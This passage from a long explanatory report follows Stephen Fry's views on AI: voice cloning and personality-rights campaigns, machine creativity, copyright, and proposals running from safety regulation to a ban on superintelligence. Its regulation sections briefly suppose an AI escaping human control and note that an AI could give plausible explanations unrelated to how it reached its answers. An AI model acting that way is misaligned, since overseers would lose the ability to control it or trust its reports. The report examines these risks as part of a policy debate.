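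### What has changed since 2023

By the end of November 2026, people in Britain still had no general right to their own voices. The government had promised a consultation on digital replicas, and a spokesperson said it wanted to address the harms "while protecting legitimate innovation". The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had also pledged to tackle abusive and non-consensual images. Equity (2026), the British performers' union, responded by asking for "personality rights", which would cover voices as well as pictures.

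On 30 November Equity published an open letter to Nandy making the same demand. Fry signed it, along with Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Equity counted more than 5,000 of its members among the signatories. Bryant (2026) gives a total of more than 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

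"Currently, there are no protections in place," the signatories wrote. This is an exaggeration for the most famous of them, since celebrities such as Irvine and Rihanna have won claims over the use of their images. It is much closer to the truth for the members of the public whom the signatories also want the law to cover.

The wording of the demand leaves unclear whether it covers all unauthorised replicas or only malicious ones. In the passage The A.V. Club quotes, the signatories ask for rights over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness to prevent "malicious" replicas. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) describes the target as "unauthorised" deepfakes. The difference matters in Fry's case because a sober account of a brave Dutch lawyer is not malicious by any ordinary standard, so a law against malicious replicas might not have covered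 his clone. Requiring consent for all replicas, however, could restrict satire unless Parliament exempted it.

Other governments have gone further. Denmark is moving to let people demand the removal of unauthorised AI copies of their face, body or voice, and seek compensation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, explicitly protects a person's voice. The European Union's AI Act instead requires people who publish deepfakes to label them as artificial. A label would have revealed that Fry's voice at CogX was artificial, but it would not have let him block the use of his voice. Caddy (2026) reports in *Taylor Swift is trying to protect her voice from AI* that even very famous people are still looking for a reliable defence.

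### Nick Cave's letter

Fry explained to Philosophy Now in 2025 why a performer might feel such a loss so keenly. A violinist has a violin, but "an actor is their instrument", and audiences pay to see a star because they recognise the body, the eyes and the voice. His argument is about who owns a performance. Whether a machine can make art is a separate question, and the best-known answer associated with Fry came from someone else.

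In August 2023 the Australian songwriter Nick Cave used his newsletter, The Red Hand Files, to argue against using ChatGPT to make songs faster and more easily. Fry read the letter aloud that November at Letters Live, a show where performers read other people's letters. Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Reads Nick Cave's Stirring Letter About ChatGPT and Human Creativity* quotes Cave's central claim, that ChatGPT "rejects any notions of creative struggle". Cave thinks this struggle gives people's lives depth and meaning. He argues that software that treats it as a waste of time turns the human spirit into a commodity, and he wants people to resist it "tooth and nail".

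Fry read the letter with such conviction that a commenter on Open Culture accused him of "pearl clutching". Others found the religious language odd coming from a well-known atheist, which is a good reason not to treat the letter as a statement of Fry's own beliefs.

Cave's argument is about what making art does for the artist, so it would hold even if ChatGPT wrote better songs than he does, but it gives listeners who only want a good song little reason to object. Cave also assumes that an easier tool removes the struggle. The musician Brian Eno described a different experience when he appeared with Fry at an event run by the software company Intercom. In Intercom's *Off Script*, he says that early synthesizers were ideal for someone who "wanted to make music but had no skills". With AI, he says, his effort goes into preparing prompts that stop the system from giving him the most probable,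 mediocre answer. But he also argued for "friction" in the same conversation, because slow work gives people time to notice what is going wrong.

### Fry on machine writing

Fry's own view is much less certain than Cave's. In the Philosophy Now interview, he allowed that human writing may be almost as "stochastic" as a machine's, and he compared a writer's style to a signature, which starts as a studied affectation and becomes one's own. He once told a chatbot that he had been to a friend's funeral, and it replied that it was sorry. When he asked whether it really was, it said of course it wasn't, but it knew this was the right thing to say. Fry pointed out that people often say "sorry" just as automatically.

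Fry thinks the main difference between people and AI is that people feel. They touch, taste and remember, and the resulting fears and desires drive what they write. He had made a similar point at King's College London in 2024, in a passage that MindBlog reproduces. He said that an AI might know every recorded fact about the First World War, but that he knew more about it because he had read Wilfred Owen's poems and could "smell, touch, hear, feel the war".

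He immediately cast doubt on this, saying that psychopaths can fake empathy convincingly and that machines will do so "very soon". He also told Philosophy Now that some people lack fellow feeling and are no less human for it.

When the magazine asked whether he had ever enjoyed an AI poem, Fry said he had done so only as an experiment, and that the same was true of 90% of human poems. He made an exception for haiku, where he couldn't tell a machine's from a great master's. This is a limited concession, since he has never been moved by any haiku and suspects the fault is his. No AI had made him laugh, and he compared its jokes to those in Christmas crackers. He agreed that the best AI verse was what Gerard Manley Hopkins called "Parnassian", competent work without inspiration, but warned that the technology would never be this primitive again.

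If the difference lies in feeling, and a reader cannot detect feeling on the page, it is unclear what the reader loses. The interviewer asked Fry whether learning that a machine had written a poem would spoil his pleasure in it, and he did not answer that part of the question. His remarks on Owen suggest that it would. He values the poems as a way into the mind of a man who was there, which a machine's war poem could not offer, however skilful it was. This argument is stronger for war poetry than for limericks or dance tunes, which people can enjoy without caring who wrote them.

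In May 2026 Intentism, an art movement that stresses the artist's intention, asked Fry about the "main intrinsic problems in AI creativity". *Interview with Sir Stephen Fry on AI and the future of Creativity* (2026) includes the question in its text but gives his answer only in a video. The interviewer suggested that intelligence without consciousness can never produce profound work, and also raised the use of writers' and musicians' work without permission.

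### Training on other people's work

Fry has said little in his own words about whether companies should be free to train AI on creative work. At King's, he came closest when he compared data to crude oil. In the passage PRINT Magazine quotes, he says that people have "freely dropped" all this data, and that the Rockefellers of big tech drill for it, refine it and sell it "back to us". He plainly dislikes the arrangement, but "freely" suggests that nobody stole the data. The word fits a joke posted on social media better than an audiobook, which a publisher sells under copyright.

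The letters he has signed are blunter. In February 2025 he joined Dua Lipa, Ed Sheeran and others in a letter to *The Times* against proposed changes to British copyright law, which they said would "devastate the industry", according to The Independent's *Stephen Fry, Andrew Lloyd-Webber and Dua Lipa among artists to protest*. The government had proposed to let developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. In the Equity letter of November 2026, Fry and the other signatories accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models", though he did not necessarily choose the wording.

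In 2009, Fry was much more relaxed about copyright, and said that if someone stole large parts of his work, he would call it a pity. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions can also be reconciled. A pirated audiobook is still Fry's performance and may even win him listeners, whereas a clone trained on that audiobook can compete with him for work.

Fry does not object to every use of generative AI in art. At CogX, shortly before he played the clip, he showed the audience four portraits of himself that the image generator Midjourney had made in the style of Edgar Degas, and said they were "not bad". Degas died in 1917, so the imitations could not threaten his livelihood. At the Intercom event, Fry predicted that people's jobs would involve more imagination and creativity as AI took over clerical work.

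At the same event he called for an international agreement that generative AI "must declare itself" and "disclose where it comes from". He did not say whether he meant only a label on the finished work or also a list of the works used in training. A list would be far more useful to an actor, because he could check it for his own recordings.

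## What Fry asks governments to do, from safety rules to a ban

A rule that AI must be identified as AI is one of Fry's milder requests. In 2017 he only wanted governments to prepare. In 2023 he called for safety rules, in 2024 for controls as strict as those on money, and in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence.

### Cars, aircraft and broadcasting

At CogX in September 2023, Fry listed the rules that govern driving. Drivers must be old enough, pass a test, carry insurance, stay sober and obey speed limits, and cars must have seat belts, crumple zones and airbags. People still die on the roads, he said, but the rules mostly keep traffic moving safely. Flying is restricted even more tightly, and broadcasters are expected to be fair, balanced, truthful and decent. In *Stephen Fry on How to use AI as a force for good*, the transcript of the speech, he asks whether people could demand similar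 oversight of AI, but he doesn't say what the rules would be, and the three comparisons lead to quite different ones.

Motoring law covers both the driver and the vehicle. For AI, that could mean compulsory insurance for developers, the equivalent of crash tests before a system goes on sale, and perhaps a licence to use the most powerful systems, though not for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday with a chatbot.

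Aviation law would be stricter, because a regulator has to approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI also wants governments to treat AI like aviation or medicine. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that people misunderstand how aviation rules work. He said that regulators check thousands of small things, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade and who in the company is responsible for risk, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. His opponent, Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied that regulators also want overall results, such as the average number of flying hours between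 failures. Both kinds of check are hard to apply to AI, because a neural network doesn't have parts that can be tested separately like turbine blades, and its failure rate on today's tasks may not predict how it will behave on new ones.

Broadcasting rules cover what goes out on air and change with public taste. Fry pointed out that television now allows language that would have been unacceptable in the 1970s, but not some portrayals of women and minorities that were normal a generation ago. However, a channel sends everyone the same programme, so any viewer can complain. A chatbot writes a different reply for each user in private, so a regulator would have to test it rather than wait for complaints.

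### The two difficulties Fry raised himself

Fry gave two reasons why his proposal might fail. The first was that rules made in the West "won't work abroad". He expected China and Russia to build AI without Western scruples, in an arms race where "we in the West will deliberately choose less powerful weapons". If the West did the same as China and Russia, it would give up the values it was defending. He compared this to John le Carré's novels, in which British spies become as ruthless as the enemy.

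Fry was talking mainly about surveillance. He expected defenders of liberty to insist on limiting AI's power to spy on citizens, which would leave China's "Big Brother AI" stronger. But spying less on its own people does not make a government weaker abroad. His argument is stronger for AI that can hack networks or direct weapons. It also depends on the assumption that only democracies restrain their developers. A month before he spoke, China had introduced rules that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Those rules support his fear about the values in Chinese AI, but they also show that an authoritarian state may regulate AI before a democracy does.

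The second difficulty was trust. Fry said that the BBC and the rules of motoring date from a time when people generally obeyed the governing class. Now, he said, people distrust governments and educated elites as much as they distrust Silicon Valley, so "we trust no one", with the possible exception of David Attenborough. This is probably too gloomy, since people who despise politicians still board aircraft that a government agency has certified. But aviation regulators earned that confidence over decades, partly by investigating crashes, and an AI regulator might not get the same chance to learn from its mistakes.

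The technology companies were also asking for regulation. Fry noted that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just met in Washington and announced an "overwhelming consensus" in favour of it. If such committed libertarians wanted government control, he said, "that must mean something". TechInformed reported that Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, called for an international approach at the same festival.

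### Regulating AI like money

A year later, in a lecture at King's College London, Fry compared AI to money. He said that AI would be almost as disruptive as money and that governments should regulate it as strictly and as "multilaterally", according to Roar News. The idea came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, according to TidBITS' summary of the lecture, thought money was a better model for controlling AI than radio, cars, the internet or even nuclear weapons. It replaced two comparisons Fry had made in 2023.

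Neither report gives details, but existing controls on money suggest what he might have in mind. Many banknotes carry a pattern that stops photocopiers from copying them, and AI output could carry a hidden mark that phones and browsers recognise. Banks must identify their customers, and companies that rent out computing power could have to do the same. Banks also hold capital against losses, and AI developers could hold it against the damage their systems do. Governments warn one another about countries with lax controls on money laundering, which makes it harder for those countries to do business.

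The comparison fails in several ways. A banknote is counterfeit if the central bank did not issue it, but sentences and faces have no issuer, so there is no official original to check them against. A stolen AI model works as well as the original, unlike a forged note, which is worthless once somebody spots it. Central banks can often stop a financial panic by lending money, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI that has escaped control. Even the rules on money have gaps, and TidBITS mentioned the trouble governments have had with cryptocurrency.

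Fry ended the lecture with a plea from Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons: "remember your humanity and forget the rest". The choice was odd because he had recommended money as a better model than nuclear weapons. Readers of TidBITS debated whether the nuclear parallel works. One pointed out that everybody understands what a bomb does, that individuals have many good uses for AI, and that corporations drive AI but don't own nuclear weapons. Another replied that people in the early atomic age had expected to use nuclear explosives for mining and for propelling aircraft.

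### Public pressure and transparency

In 2024 Fry no longer hoped that the companies would help. He called Musk and Zuckerberg history's worst polluters and accused their companies of pouring out "toxic particulates and stinking effluvia". GMX's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk branded 'worst polluters in human history'* treats this partly as an environmental complaint, but the words it quotes are about "the waters of our culture".

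Fry called on the public to put pressure on political leaders "from all sides". King's College London quotes his list of who should join in, which includes academics, unions, students, pensioners, the police and judges. He did not say which law they should demand.

Marcus Weldon, the former president of Bell Labs, was more specific. He wrote a response within about a week, but he was hardly a detached reviewer. He had discussed the lecture with Fry on stage, and he chaired the advisory council of the institute that hosted it. Weldon, in *Reflections*, proposed five rules:

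- An AI must identify itself as one when a person asks.
- It must reveal its goals, where its training data came from, and how accurate it is on known tests.
- If it recommends or moderates content, it must disclose this and say what principle it follows.
- It must not use what it learns about people to their material detriment.
- It must explain its answers in words that people can understand.

Weldon thought these rules would help stop machines from fraudulently posing as people, as protections against counterfeiting help maintain trust in money. The first would be easy for an honest company to follow, but a fraudster would ignore it, and the victim of a convincing fake may never think to ask. The fourth is a limit on the use of data rather than a form of transparency. The fifth conflicts with Weldon's view that the reasoning of such systems will be "impenetrable or unfathomable". An AI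 could satisfy the rule with a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, Fry signed a much stronger demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation whose president is Tegmark. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Its preamble says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, and lists the dangers of superintelligence, from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

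The signatories have little else in common. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed. Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg did not, and neither did anyone notable from their companies, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*.

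Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The organisers reported in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that the total had reached almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The Future of Life Institute's latest figure, which dates from some time after late March 2026, is 134,015.

*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a comment Fry issued of his own. He said that to get the most from AI there was "simply no need" for superintelligence, which he called "a frontier too far". He added that it would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control".

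The second part of this goes beyond the text he signed. The statement defines superintelligence by what it can do and leaves open whether people could control it. If superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the ban would be permanent. The claim that nobody needs superintelligence is also debatable. AI tools may well deliver most of the benefits people want, but a patient with an incurable disease might reasonably want the most capable AI that could be made safe.

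### What the statement leaves undefined

The statement is about thirty words long and does not say how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it. Ball asked listeners to imagine an AI that had solved the open problems in mathematics, greatly sped up science, and become better than any human at law and programming. He expected something like it by about 2030 and thought it could be safe, but feared that a legal definition of superintelligence would include it in the ban.

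Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and his example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because the FDA had refused to approve it. Tegmark mistakenly said that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, though the FDA's refusal supports his argument better than his version does.

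The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the book Fry endorsed, has a far more drastic proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would limit the computing used to train a model, prohibiting runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models. But training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would prevent developers from training even new models that fall well short of superintelligence. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, and the halt could last for decades.

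Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. So some people who share the statement's aims have read it as a call for safety standards, and others as a call for a worldwide halt. Fry has not said which he wants, though his comment suggests something closer to the halt.

It is also unclear from the statement who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Governments could set up a body like the UN's climate panel, but they would have to choose its members from researchers who disagree about whether the danger is real. Including researchers from AI companies would give a vote to people with money at stake, but excluding them would leave out many of those who know the systems best. It is just as unclear whether "strong public buy-in" means a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, and which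 countries' publics count.

### Would a worldwide ban end the arms race?

In principle, a worldwide ban, unlike a national one, would answer Fry's 2023 objection, because no country would have to hold back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would press other countries to join, using sanctions if necessary.

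Such an agreement would depend on verification, since neither government would take the other's word. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them, so inspectors could trace them. The agreement would ban keeping more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside monitored sites. Checking this is much easier than checking whether an AI has good values. But Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms could make the limits less effective, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist.

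In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a precedent offered by the technology ethicist Tristan Harris, who signed the statement: China's president, Xi Jinping, asked to add an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. That shows the two governments can agree about AI, but they gave up little by doing so, because neither wanted to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine. A limit on powerful AI would require both to give up something they want.

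Even a successful ban on superintelligence would not stop much of the arms race Fry warns about. The Chinese surveillance he described at CogX doesn't require superintelligence, so it would remain legal. The proposed coalition would also worsen the problem of trust he raises, because the government whose AI he fears most would help to run it.

### Critics of the statement and its famous signatories

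Ball mainly objected that the ideas of superintelligence and of a ban are "quite nebulous", but he also worried that a ban would give some approved group a monopoly. He argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt someone. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it explicitly welcomes AI tools.

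Supporters replied that a statement of principle can come before a detailed plan. Tegmark said campaigners had called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to apply. He also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. This surprised the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Ball's objection about monopoly is serious, but it doesn't show that a free race would be safer.

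Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the statement a futile attempt to halt technological progress. Fry expressed a similar view in 2017, when he said that no technology had ever been stopped.

Other critics think the campaign has picked the wrong danger. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reports an objection from the website Futurism that AI can cause chaos long before it reaches superintelligence. Emily Bender, from whom Fry borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots", similarly says that AI companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power" draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She also co-hosts a podcast that mocked a panel on existential risk featuring Tegmark (Bender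 and Hanna, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, 2026). These present harms are real, but the objection applies less to Fry than to campaigners who ignore them, because he has spent years complaining about fraud, cloning and the power of technology companies.

The celebrities attracted some mockery. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* commented, "Even Prince Harry has something to say about AI." Tegmark saw their presence as progress. He told O'Brien that in the past it had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds", and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, similarly said that critics used to dismiss worries about superintelligence for lack of scientific and public support.

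An actor's signature is not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. Fry more or less admitted this at CogX, when he said that others were far better qualified to discuss technical matters, but that obvious things sometimes need repeating. But a computer scientist's opinion on how much risk society should accept counts for no more than his. Fry's comment claims that people don't need superintelligence and that they could never control it, and he is better qualified to make the first claim than the second.

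Polls are a better guide to public opinion than a list of famous names. In a poll of American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). The institute surveyed only Americans and, as a campaign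 group, could choose favourable questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 64% and 5%.

### What governments have done since

In an earlier open letter, in March 2023, the institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no major company paused. Musk signed the letter while he was founding his own AI company. Tegmark said he now hoped to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in".

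In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems, much as Ball had predicted. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

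On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is closer to the multilateral regulation that Fry asked for in 2024 than to the ban he backed in 2025. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that without new guardrails AI could soon reach a "tipping point" and do more harm than good. He also shared expert advice that the technology could advance faster than people can control it (Lynch and Corbett, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, 2026).
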